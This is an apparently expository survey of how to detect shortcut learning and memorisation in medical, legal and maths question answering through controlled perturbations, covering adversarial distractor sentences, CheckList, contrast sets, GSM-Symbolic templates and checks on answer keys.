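# Detecting shortcut learning in domain question answering by controlled changes to the input

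## What a shortcut is and how a changed question exposes it

Question answering systems are computer programs that answer questions written in ordinary language. Some receive only the question, while others also receive a passage to read or a list of options. In a specialist domain such as medicine or law, a correct answer depends on facts (a patient's test results, the terms of a contract) and on rules for drawing a conclusion from them. A system can still give the correct answer without using the facts or the rules, because something else in the question happens to be associated with that answer. Researchers test for this by changing the question in a controlled way and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

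Most of today's systems are language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. A model answers a question by repeating that prediction until the answer is complete. Many models first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that a few worked examples in the prompt improved large models' results on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. Developers have since trained models to write the steps unprompted, as *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) notes.

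A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and a system's score is usually the share it gets right. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, which has 12,723 English multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams and mock tests, along with larger sets in Chinese. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that take several steps to solve. GSM8K matters here because its names and numbers are easy to vary, as the later GSM-Symbolic test does. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of legal reasoning tasks built with contributors from law and computer science.

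One MedQA question describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urination for three days and mentions unprotected sex on a recent trip. His urine contains white blood cells and tests positive for leukocyte esterase, an enzyme those cells release, but nothing grows in culture. The options are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis. The answer is chlamydia, in large part because of the urine findings. A system that had only learned to associate unprotected sex and painful urination with the word "chlamydia" would also be marked correct.

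### Shortcut learning

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer on a test but is not what makes the answer right. Shortcut learning occurs when training makes a system depend on such cues. The standard account, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), uses "shortcut" for the whole decision rule, which does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. It calls the cue a shortcut feature. Its examples come mostly from images. A network that seems to recognise cows fails when the cow stands on a beach, because it had been relying on the grass. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals partly by using a metal token on the scan, which identified the hospital and therefore indicated the local rate of pneumonia. In language, the model BERT could pick the correct line of argument more often than chance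 from the presence of the word "not".

Ordinary testing misses this, and a toy experiment in the same paper shows why. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve that task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. All three score equally well on new images from the same source, so the score doesn't reveal which rule the network uses. When the experimenters moved the shapes to other corners, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned position.

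Most benchmarks do little to expose shortcuts because their test questions share the patterns of their training questions. Jin and colleagues, for example, split MedQA at random into training, development and test sets, so any habit of the exam writers that gives away answers in one set is likely to appear in the others.

### An early case: sentences added to a passage

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) applied the idea to question answering before the current kind of language model existed. Its results don't measure current systems, but its design is still the basic one.

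Jia and Liang worked with SQuAD, a Stanford benchmark of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which the answer is always a stretch of text from the paragraph. One question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. A system called BiDAF correctly answered John Elway, who is named in the paragraph. Jia and Liang then added a sentence at the end about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Although this sentence has no bearing on the question, BiDAF changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

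They produced such sentences in four steps. A program first altered the question, swapping names and numbers for similar ones and other words for their opposites, so that a statement built from it could not answer the original. It then chose a false answer of the right type, such as a person for a person or a city for a city. Next, it used about fifty grammatical rules to combine the altered question and the false answer into a statement. Finally, crowdworkers corrected the English, and three other workers removed any sentence that was ungrammatical or conflicted with the correct answer.

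The average F1 score of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. F1 measures word overlap between the given and the correct answer, on a scale to 100. The drop slightly overstates the effect, because for each question the procedure tried up to five sentences and kept the one that lowered the score most. People's scores also fell under this worst-case selection, from 92.6 to 79.5. The fairer comparison uses a single sentence picked at random. In that test people scored 89.2 and the sixteen systems averaged about 47, which is still a large gap.

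Two results besides the fall in scores strengthen the case that the systems relied on matching words. When one of the four systems that Jia and Liang studied closely lost a correct answer, it took its new one from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. This is the error that word matching would produce. The systems also kept their correct answers more often when the question repeated a run of words from the original paragraph, which again fits word matching.

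Training BiDAF on paragraphs with added sentences raised its score on the attack from 34.8 to 70.4. When Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the front of the paragraph and used different false answers, the retrained system's score dropped to 39.2. It had apparently replaced its old shortcut with a new one, learning to discount last sentences and a few stock names.

### What the comparison rests on

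A perturbation is a deliberate, recorded change to a question, made to see whether the answer changes as it should. The changed question is called a variant. As in any controlled experiment, the tester changes one thing, holds the rest fixed, determines the correct answer to the variant, and compares the system's answer with it. Jia and Liang, for example, added one sentence to a paragraph and left its original text, the question and the correct answer unchanged. Geirhos and colleagues report an older example, from a personal communication, of rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, though they seemed to be using fine differences of colour. Once the experimenters controlled for smell, the apparent ability to distinguish the colours disappeared.

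Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, offer a notation that makes the reasoning exact. They write the observed result on a question as

φ = θ + s(x) + ε

where θ is the system's true level on that question, s(x) is a systematic shift due to the way this particular version x puts it, and ε is random error. A benchmark normally contains one wording of each question, so θ and s(x) arrive mixed together and no amount of averaging over the benchmark will separate them for a given item. A variant x′ supplies a second equation. Subtracting the first from it gives

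φ′ − φ = (θ′ − θ) + (s(x′) − s(x)) + (ε′ − ε)

If the variant requires the same knowledge and is no harder, the first bracket is zero. The last bracket averages out over many questions, leaving the effect of the change itself. Keeping the first bracket at zero is the more difficult part, since a careless edit can easily make a question harder as well as different.

### Four reasons for a wrong answer

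A system that answers an original correctly and its variant wrongly may have done so for any of four reasons.

- A shortcut: the system answers "chlamydia" because the history mentions unprotected sex, and repeats it after an editor has rewritten the findings to describe syphilis.
- A memorised original: the system met a problem about five boxes of 12 pencils in training, together with its answer, and still returns 60 when each box holds 14.
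- Missing knowledge: the variant replaces a common drug with a rare one whose side effects the system never learned.
- A chance slip: the system correctly sets up 17 × 6, writes 112, and on a second run writes 102.

A model can memorise an original question only if there is contamination, meaning that test questions or answers were in its training data. Contamination does not guarantee memorising, because the model may retain nothing usable from a question that appeared once among a great deal of other text.

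In the notation above, the first bracket covers missing knowledge, the middle one covers both shortcuts and memorised originals, and the last covers chance slips. A single comparison therefore cannot distinguish a shortcut from a memorised original. More questions can, because a shortcut should keep working on a freshly written question that contains the same cue, and a memorised answer should not. Repeated runs will reveal chance slips, and a direct question about the rare drug will reveal missing knowledge.

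A correct answer to the original question needs as much scrutiny as a wrong answer to the variant. Jo and Wilson describe a family of models from educational testing that give each question two error rates: the probability of a slip, when a person has all the required skills but answers wrongly, and the probability of a guess, when a person lacks them but answers correctly by chance or through a shortcut. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. In any test, a QA system will therefore answer some original questions correctly by luck, and it will get some of those wrong in the variant whatever the edit was.

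### Evidence from behaviour

All of this evidence is behavioural. The experimenter infers what kind of rule would produce the pattern of questions and answers, but does not see the computation inside the model. A chain of thought does not reveal that computation either, because a model can write steps that had no part in producing its answer.

A wrong answer to a well-made variant counts against the claim that the system was using the relevant facts and rules. A right answer is weaker evidence for that claim, because it excludes only the shortcuts that the variant breaks. In the stars-and-moons task, for example, randomising the size of the shapes would defeat a rule that counts pixels but not one based on position, so the network, which relies on position, would still pass. Geirhos and colleagues warn against assuming that human-like performance implies a human-like strategy. They borrow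 a maxim from animal psychology: never credit a system with a high-level ability when shortcut learning would adequately explain the result. This is a sensible rule about the burden of proof, but it does not establish that a shortcut was at work in any given case.

### Why a high score no longer settles the matter

In 2020 the best method that Jin and colleagues tried on the English MedQA questions scored 36.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues tested 28 model configurations on the 1,273 test questions between 6 and 12 October 2026 for *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol, at a low reasoning setting, scored highest with 96.86%, or 40 wrong answers. On the *MedQA* leaderboard of 16 April 2026 from Vals AI, an independent testing company, the top four models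 scored between 96.3% and 96.6%. Vals AI has stopped running new models on the benchmark because, it says, almost all recent models exceed 95%. That claim is broader than its own table supports, since 13 of the 95 entries exceed 95%, but the top models have little room left to improve. Nananukul and Kejriwal use 87% as the human expert score for comparison.

Models cannot gain all of the remaining few per cent on MedQA. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), US primary care physicians rechecked the dataset for questions with missing information, wrong answer keys or more than one defensible answer. Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 test questions that may depend on an image missing from the dataset, but excluding them brought the best score only to 96.91%.

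A model could score 96% in several ways, and Nananukul and Kejriwal list three: it may reason through the case, recognise the answer among the options, or remember the question. To test for memory, they showed twelve models only the answer options from 2,576 medical exam questions, including all the MedQA test questions, and asked the models to reconstruct each question. The strongest model produced a matching question 26.8% of the time and the weakest 9.3%. For every model, the largest group of questions was the one it answered correctly but could not reconstruct, and Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that familiarity does not account for most of the score. That seems right, but the test measures memory only indirectly. It could overstate memory, because a model can infer a plausible question from distinctive options without having seen it. It could also understate memory, because recalling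 an answer from the full question is easier than recalling the question from four short options.

*ClinEdge* (2026) attributes part of models' high multiple-choice accuracy to recognition of cues in the options, because scores fall when researchers change or remove them. One study of MedQA, for example, replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". Freyer and colleagues did not measure how much of MedQA was in their models' training data, and they leave robustness to changes in wording for future work.

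## Choosing a change and fixing the expected answer in advance

To test for a shortcut, the tester first writes down a guess about what it is, such as a direct link from "unprotected sex" to "chlamydia" in the MedQA question about the 27-year-old man. The tester then looks for a change to the question that makes the shortcut and the intended reasoning lead to different answers. For example, the tester could rewrite the findings to describe syphilis while keeping the history the same.

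Many changes fail this requirement. If the patient's age goes from 27 to 29, both routes still lead to chlamydia, and the tester learns nothing about which one the system took. Deleting the sexual history removes the suspected cue, but it also removes legitimate evidence. Without that history, white blood cells in urine with a negative culture could point to tuberculosis, one of the options. In specialist domains the cue is often part of the evidence, so an expert has to judge such a change before anyone runs it.

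Making the same edit with and without the suspected cue can help. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, did this with 50 problems from LeetCode, a site for coding practice. They suspected that models recognised a problem by the descriptive name of the function they had to write. When they reversed a key word, such as changing "max" to "min", the median pass rate on the old problem's tests was still 46%. When they also replaced the function name with a neutral word, it fell to 34%, so the name accounts for part of the failure to react to the edit. However, they had no tests for the new problems, so a program that failed the old tests counted as a reaction even if it was also wrong for the new problem.

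### What each change can show

The table below uses a constructed question. A lease lets the landlord end the agreement if the rent is more than 30 days late, and Anna Reed's rent is 35 days late. Can the landlord end the lease? The answer is yes.

| Change | Example | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Anna Reed becomes Omar Haddad | Dependence on a name or a memorised original | Whether the system used the 30-day rule |
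| Numbers within a range | 35 days becomes 50 | Dependence on one familiar figure | Whether the system compared the figure with the limit |
| Numbers across a threshold | 35 days becomes 20 | Failure to apply the limit | Which cue the system used instead |
| Wording | "End the lease" becomes "terminate the tenancy" | Dependence on a phrase | Anything about shortcuts, if the meaning also changed |
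| Order | The facts come before the rule | Dependence on position | Whether the system used the content |
| Irrelevant clause | "The flat has two balconies" | Distraction by extra material | Whether a system that passes used the relevant facts |
| Options | "None of the other answers" replaces the correct option | Dependence on recognising an option | Whether the unusual option was simply harder |
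| Removed evidence | The number of days disappears | Ability to answer without the evidence | Whether the answer came from a shortcut, memory or knowledge |

All of these are changes to the question or its material; editing the model's written reasoning tests something else.

Good performance after the evidence is removed does not prove that a model is using a shortcut. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested models on 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, and without the supporting passages they kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance. On the three most recent test sets, a classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, and the researchers found no sign of memorisation, so the models most likely relied on biomedical knowledge rather than a shortcut in the questions.

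Changing the options carries a different risk, because an edit can leave a question with two correct options or none. *LANTERN* (2026) substitutes phrases such as "None of These" and "Both A and B", and builds every version to have exactly one correct option.

### Two kinds of change and four outcomes

An answer-preserving change leaves the correct answer the same, while an answer-changing change makes a different answer correct. The same kind of edit can be either, depending on the question. Changing 35 days to 50 preserves the answer about the lease, but changing a number in a GSM8K problem usually changes the result. A legal prediction should change when a decisive fact changes, but not when a party's name does.

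Suppose a system has answered the original correctly. Its answer to the variant then has one of four outcomes.

| | The system gives the same answer | The system gives a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-preserving change | Correct, but also what a system that ignored the edited part would do | Wrong: over-sensitivity |
| Answer-changing change | Wrong: over-stability | Correct only if it is the new correct answer |

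*DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading comprehension benchmark, has separate test sets for over-sensitivity and over-stability. Its baseline systems' scores dropped more on the over-stability set. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) described systems that relied on a few words of a question even when other words should have mattered.

A constructed example shows why a test needs both kinds of change. A system ignores the question and always says "yes" when tested on 100 questions about late rent, half with the correct answer "yes" and half with "no". If each question is paired with a version that changes the tenant's name, the system gives the same answer twice in all 100 pairs, so it passes every stability test. If each question is instead paired with a version that moves the number of days across the 30-day limit, the correct answer changes in every pair, but the system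 still says "yes" to both questions.

| System | New name: pairs with the same answer | Days cross the limit: pairs with a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | 100 | 0 |
| Has memorised the originals and switches its answer after any edit | 0 | 100 |
| Applies the 30-day rule | 100 | 100 |

Average accuracy would not show that the first system's answers don't respond to the edits, because the system correctly answers exactly half the questions in all three versions. Average accuracy can also miss changes in real models' answers. When *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) edited logic questions, accuracy barely changed for most models, although individual predictions switched.

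Changes that keep the answer and changes that alter it should also resemble each other. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) examined networks trained to ignore harmless additions to a graph. For one network on small graphs, answer-changing edits inside the original graph revealed no damage, but answer-changing additions revealed a weaker response. These were graph problems rather than questions in words, but the lesson is easy to apply. A tester who changes 35 days to 50, which keeps the answer, should pair that with a change from 35 to 20, which alters it, and not only with a rewritten rule.

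### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language systems with both kinds of change. It adapts metamorphic testing from software engineering, in which the tester changes a program's input and checks whether the new output relates to the original output as it should. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that preserves the answer and expects the same output. In a directional expectation test, the tester makes a change with a known effect and expects an output consistent with that effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make a program rate the tweet as more positive.

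One of their examples uses the same edit for both tests. The task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Replacing a person's name in both questions preserves the answer, while replacing it in only one makes the questions different. Two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, failed 11.8% and 9.4% of the tests that changed the name in both questions, but 35.1% and 30.1% of those that changed it in only one. Invariance tests alone would have made the models' handling of names look much better than it was.

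CheckList also shows how to turn a written guess into a test. Suppose the guess is that a reading system associates doctors with men. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a version of BERT statements such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor instead, it wrongly chose the woman 3.2% of the time. When the job was secretary, most of its errors were choosing the woman.

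*Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) points out that CheckList's paired tests compare two outputs without checking whether either is correct. Testers can therefore use questions without an answer key, but a system can pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer twice. For this reason, a test of medical or legal questions needs an answer key too.

Some evidence suggests that planning the tests helps. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 18 people to spend two hours looking for faults in a model. Those who received a list of abilities to test, such as negation, found an average of 5.5 faults worth fixing, compared with 2.2 for those without it. Each group had only six people, and the participants themselves judged which faults were worth fixing.

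### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that a benchmark's creators should make small edits to its test questions by hand, usually changing the answer. The edited versions of one question form a contrast set. The researchers made such sets for ten benchmarks. In DROP, which asks for calculations over a paragraph, they changed "shortest" to "longest", swapped the dates of two events or added a step to the calculation. For most benchmarks, an edit took one to three minutes.

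Their strictest score counts a set as right only if the system answers every member correctly, including the original. A DROP system scored 79.9 on the original test and 54.2 on the edited questions, but got 39.0% of whole sets right. Whole-set scoring gives no credit to a system that repeats one answer throughout a set whose correct answers differ. Larger sets are also harder to get entirely right. A system that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would complete 64% of pairs but only 33% of sets of five, so testers should report set size with the score.

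An edited question may be harder than the original, so Gardner and colleagues checked for this on four benchmarks. Team members who had not written the edits answered at least 100 original questions and a variant of each, and scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the variants. Their largest drop was on Quoref, which tests whether a reader can tell whom a pronoun or phrase refers to. The system's score on Quoref dropped by 15.1 points, and harder or less clear questions may explain part of that drop, but probably not all of it.

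Gardner and colleagues also recommend listing the abilities under test before editing, and keeping models out of the editing process. An editor who watches a model's answers will gradually start choosing edits that target that model's particular weaknesses.

### Both kinds of change in one study

Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025) applied both kinds of change to the same benchmark in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They started with 520 yes/no questions from LogicBench, which covers nine rules of inference. In a typical problem, the premises are that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, and the question is whether Socrates is mortal.

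To change the input without changing the answer, they put one, two or four irrelevant sentences before the premises. These were facts from Wikipedia, logical statements such as "All dresses are clothes", or truisms such as "True is not false". To change the answer, they negated part of a premise, so that it might become "All men are immortal". The new premise contradicts common knowledge, but the correct answer depends only on what follows from the text, so it reverses. They applied the two kinds of change separately and together, which gave seven versions of the benchmark.

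The seven models were GPT-4o mini and two sizes each of Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3.1. Each model answered directly, after a chain of thought, and by translating the text into formal logic for a theorem prover, a program that mechanically works out what follows. When irrelevant sentences were added, average accuracy for direct answers and chain of thought stayed between 73% and 74%, while the translation method lost 4 to 11 points. Counterfactual premises lowered average accuracy by 12 to 13 points, with or without formal logic.

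The difference between the two changes is consistent with models answering partly from prior knowledge. The correct answer still agrees with that knowledge when irrelevant sentences are added, but conflicts with it when a premise says that men are immortal. Hoppe and colleagues suggest that the models either could not override prior knowledge or had memorised answers. The translation results fit the models misreading the premises, because the prover has no prior knowledge about men. The models' formulas were no less grammatical than before, so the models had probably mistranslated the negation.

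Two features of the design make the size of the drop an uncertain measure of reliance on prior belief. First, 340 of the 520 original questions have the answer "no", whereas the 160 counterfactual questions are evenly split. A system that always answered "no" would fall from 65% to 50% regardless of the premises, so a bias towards "no" could account for some of the 12 to 13 points. Second, the prompts warned that some of the context might be irrelevant, and two of the three worked examples contained irrelevant material, which may have made the models look more robust to added sentences. The study still shows that a test with added sentences alone would have missed a weakness.

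*CRiT-QA* (2026) has since combined counterfactual facts with distracting material in multi-step questions. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) found that six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were still far from perfect at working out the consequences of hypothetical premises. Its questions require long, open-ended answers, so we can't infer from this result how those models would do on the LogicBench variants.

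### Checking the new answer key

The tester has to decide the correct answer to every variant before running any system on it. A mistake in the answer key looks just like the effect being tested. If 5 of 100 edits meant to change the answer actually preserve it, a perfect system will be wrongly marked as over-stable five times. For models that answer about 96% of MedQA questions correctly, an error of that size could account for an entire measured drop in accuracy.

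Automatic edits are a common source of such mistakes. *perturber* (2026), a tool for making edits that should keep the meaning, used a language model to judge 313 pairs of original and edited text. The judge found the same meaning in every pair with a formatting change but in only 74% of pairs with word-level changes. Adding a second judge helps but does not guarantee that an edit is correct. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) accepted an edit when two models approved it, and calls this "a filter, not verified correctness".

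When a rule determines the answer, the tester can compute it. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) attaches a symbolic proof to each edited physics question to show that the answer has stayed the same. In *CLIR-Bench*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived the answers to 6,600 questions about intensive-care patients from timestamped records, using a fixed rule for each task, and had people check the results. A computed answer can still be wrong if its source is wrong or incomplete. *Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?* (2026) takes its correct treatments from a database of biomedical relations and warns that the database's missing links and outdated information carry over to those answers.

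For other questions, two experts should answer each variant independently, without seeing the intended answer or any model's output. If they disagree with each other or with the intended answer, the tester resolves the disagreement or discards the variant, and records the reason. The tester also reports the share of variants discarded.

*TWIST* (2026), a benchmark for conversational memory, shows why it is useful to record the reasons for rejecting questions. Two people labelled 200 candidate questions without seeing the intended answers, and 161 were kept. Both had marked 31 questions as lacking necessary information. This record led the developers to a faulty batch, because 26 of the 31 came from two rounds of generation they had run to fill a quota. The developers also report agreement of 0.565 before filtering and 0.851 afterwards, but warn that the higher figure is not an independent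 measure of reliability, because the filter had removed the disputed questions.

Discard rates in ordinary question writing give a rough idea of how many changed questions may fail review. Experts rejected 226 of 1,164 questions (19.4%) for *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean test of factual knowledge. *ListQA* (2026) discarded 10% of its questions, then audited 481 of those it kept and found errors in eight. A tester should report discards separately for each kind of change, because if answer-changing edits fail review more often, the remaining set will be smaller and perhaps easier.

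The experts should also say whether the original answer is still defensible. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), an audit of 14 models on medical questions, two clinicians found that the original answer was still defensible for 98.5% of the edits used for the main result. A model that kept its answer after one of those edits had not necessarily made a mistake, even if its written reasoning ignored the new evidence.

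## Writing templates that vary names and numbers

When a formula determines the answer to a question, a tester can write the question once as a template and have a program generate the variants and their answer key. The template has slots for names, numbers or facts and includes a rule that computes the correct answer from them. School maths suits this method best. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known templates, which it made from GSM8K problems. Researchers have since written others for finance and engineering. Clinical and legal questions seldom have a formula, so templates for them need some other explicit rule.

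### Building a template

The tester starts from a solved problem. "Sophia peels 6 shrimps a minute and fries 30 shrimps in 10 minutes. How many minutes does she need to peel and fry 90 shrimps?" Peeling takes 90 ÷ 6 = 15 minutes. Frying three batches at 10 minutes each takes 30 minutes, so the answer is 45.

The next step is to mark every detail that can vary while the method of solution stays the same. Here those are the name, the food and all four numbers:

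*{name} peels {p} {food} a minute and fries {b} {food} in {t} minutes. How many minutes does she need to peel and fry {n} {food}?*

Each slot then needs a list or range of allowed values. This example follows a GSM-Symbolic template that Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) print in full in *LPDS*. In that template, p runs from 4 to 15, b from 20 to 50 in steps of five, t from 5 to 20, and n from 60 to 200 in steps of ten. The name comes from a list of women's names, and the food from a list that includes shrimps, onions and clams.

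Constraints rule out combinations that make no sense. In this template, p and b must both divide n exactly, which guarantees a whole-number answer. If the program draws p = 7 and n = 100, peeling would take 14.29 minutes, so the program discards the draw and tries again. Of the 20,160 combinations of the four numbers, only 2,096 satisfy both constraints. Totals of 110, 130, 170 and 190 never appear because no permitted batch size divides them, while 120 and 180 account for about a third of the valid combinations. A tester should therefore check the generated numbers as well as the specified ranges.

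The last part is the formula for the answer:

answer = n/p + (n/b) × t

The program can now generate as many variants as the tester needs. Three of them are below, with the original for comparison.

| | Name and food | p | b | t | n | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Sophia, shrimps | 6 | 30 | 10 | 90 | 15 + 3 × 10 = 45 |
| New name and food | Claire, onions | 6 | 30 | 10 | 90 | 15 + 3 × 10 = 45 |
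| New numbers | Sophia, shrimps | 5 | 25 | 8 | 150 | 30 + 6 × 8 = 78 |
| Both | Sarah, clams | 12 | 20 | 15 | 180 | 15 + 9 × 15 = 150 |

The first variant preserves the answer and the other two change it, so a system that had memorised "45" would pass the first and fail the others.

### Checking the template

A mistake in a template reappears in every variant, so checking a template matters more than checking a question written by hand. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a program to confirm that none of the original values remained in each template's text, that the original values met the constraints, and that the formula returned the original answer. They then read ten random variants of each template themselves.

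The human reading is necessary because a wrong formula can still give the right answer for the original values. Suppose the tester overlooks that the number of batches varies and writes the rule as n/p + 3 × t. This rule still gives 45 for the original problem, but it gives 54 instead of 78 for the variant with new numbers.

After running the models, Mirzadeh and colleagues reviewed every question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. This is a sensible way to find bad answer keys, but it covers only questions that models seem to get wrong, so any corrections will tend to raise the models' scores.

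### Names that carry information

The shrimp template uses "she" for the cook, so its list contains only women's names. If the list included Omar, it would be unclear in some variants who "she" was, and a wrong answer might result from that ambiguity. The tester can either restrict the list, as here, or make the pronoun a slot that changes with the name.

In professional subjects, names often convey facts that can affect the answer. Replacing Anna Reed with "Reed Holdings" in the question about late rent would turn a person into a company, and different rules might then apply to the lease. Because this changes a fact, the tester should work out the answer again rather than assume it stays the same. The tester could also state the fact outright ("a company called Reed Holdings") and vary only the rest of the name.

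Famous names can also conflict with the numbers. One finance template, as Mondorf and colleagues print it, gives companies such as Apple and Microsoft a tax expense of between $25,000 and $50,000, when their real tax bills run to billions. A model that does worse with "Apple" than with an invented company may be reacting to the implausible figure rather than depending on the name. Templates can avoid this problem by using invented names.

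### What GSM-Symbolic found in 2024

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote 100 templates and generated 50 variants of each. They divided the 5,000 questions into 50 sets, each with one variant of every template, and compared 25 models' scores across the sets. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and o1-preview, both among the strongest of 2024. They gave each model eight worked examples and had it write a chain of thought before answering.

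The same model could score quite differently on different sets. The gap between best and worst was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, although every set required the same solution methods. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 21 of the 25 models had a score on the 100 original questions that was high compared with their scores on the variants, and suggest contamination as one explanation.

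Mirzadeh and colleagues also varied names and numbers separately. With new names alone, the model's average score across the question sets stayed close to its score on the original questions. New numbers lowered the average further and spread the scores more widely, and changing both had the largest effect. In a 2025 critique, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argue that several of the study's differences are not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this would follow from the critics' assumptions, but they dispute those assumptions.

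If the difference between names and numbers is real, the model may have memorised the original questions, or it may make more mistakes with unfamiliar numbers. Counting how many wrong answers match the original question's answer could distinguish these explanations, much as Jia and Liang traced wrong answers to the sentence they had added.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to rule out poor arithmetic by keeping the numbers close to those in GSM8K. But the constraints rejected so many draws that they had to widen the ranges to get enough variants, and more answers had three digits as a result. They then checked the equations in Gemma2-9B's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. They concluded that arithmetic was unlikely to explain the large drops.

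That small difference matters because one wrong equation is enough to make a solution wrong. If a solution has four equations and errors are independent, the chance of getting them all right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. Gemma2-9B's average fell by about 8 points, from 87 on the originals to 79.1 on the variants, so arithmetic slips might explain about a quarter of its drop.

### Easier and harder versions

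Mirzadeh and colleagues made three more versions of the templates by removing or adding clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so the correct answer for the price of a 60-minute call is $31.

- M1 removes one clause. Without the cheaper rate, the call costs $36.
- P1 adds one clause. A rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes brings the price to $24.
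- P2 adds two. A 25% discount on bills over $10, on top of the extra rate, makes it $18.

Mondorf and colleagues later described the sentences added in P1 and P2 as irrelevant, but here each one changes the answer. (Mirzadeh and colleagues did test irrelevant clauses, in a separate version that lowered scores far more.)

The table shows average scores for four of the models. It leaves out several others because their published results seem to contain copying errors. For example, Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version scored 50 and 33 on the original questions, but both are listed at exactly 25.6 on the variants.

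| Model | 100 originals | M1 | Standard variants | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 87.6 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 |
| Gemma2-27B | 92.0 | 90.2 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |

GPT-4o lost almost nothing on the standard variants, so even in 2024 new names and numbers mainly hurt smaller models. The harder versions separate the models much more clearly, but they are poor evidence about shortcuts, because a question with more steps is harder for any solver. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that accuracy falls faster as they add clauses, which they read as a sign of pattern matching. But adding one clause can add several steps. The phone question needs one multiplication in its M1 form and four operations in its standard form.

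### Changing the format of a number

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, made smaller changes to GSM8K questions. Of their 677 pairs of originals and variants, 341 swap the characters' names, and 336 rewrite numbers in another format, such as "$5" as "5 dollars" or "60%" as "60 percent". Neither change affects the arithmetic or the answer. The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and counted a flip only when a model changed from a right answer to a wrong one.

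| Model | All pairs | New names | New number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These rates are surprisingly high, and the last column needs particular caution. Han and colleagues later tried to repair 305 of Mistral's failures, which is 45.1% of all 677 pairs, so the rates appear to be shares of all pairs and not just those with a correct original. If so, Mistral answered at least 63.1% of the originals in the number-format group correctly. Han and colleagues used version 0.2 of the model and don't report its score on the originals, but Mirzadeh and colleagues report GSM8K scores of only 39.7% for version 0.1 and 56.2% for version 0.3. The discrepancy could come from an easier selection of questions, a different prompt, or a scoring program that failed to read an answer written as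 "18 dollars". The name-swap rates don't have this problem, but like the others they leave out flips from wrong to right and so overstate the net loss.

Han and colleagues also looked inside the models to find where the failures arise. A language model passes text through a series of layers, 32 in Mistral and Llama and 28 in Qwen. At each layer, the researchers read off the token the model would produce if it stopped there, and noted the first layer at which the original and the variant led to different tokens. In pairs that flipped, the tokens first differed about two layers earlier on average than in pairs that did not (layer 9.1 versus 11.6 in Mistral, for example).

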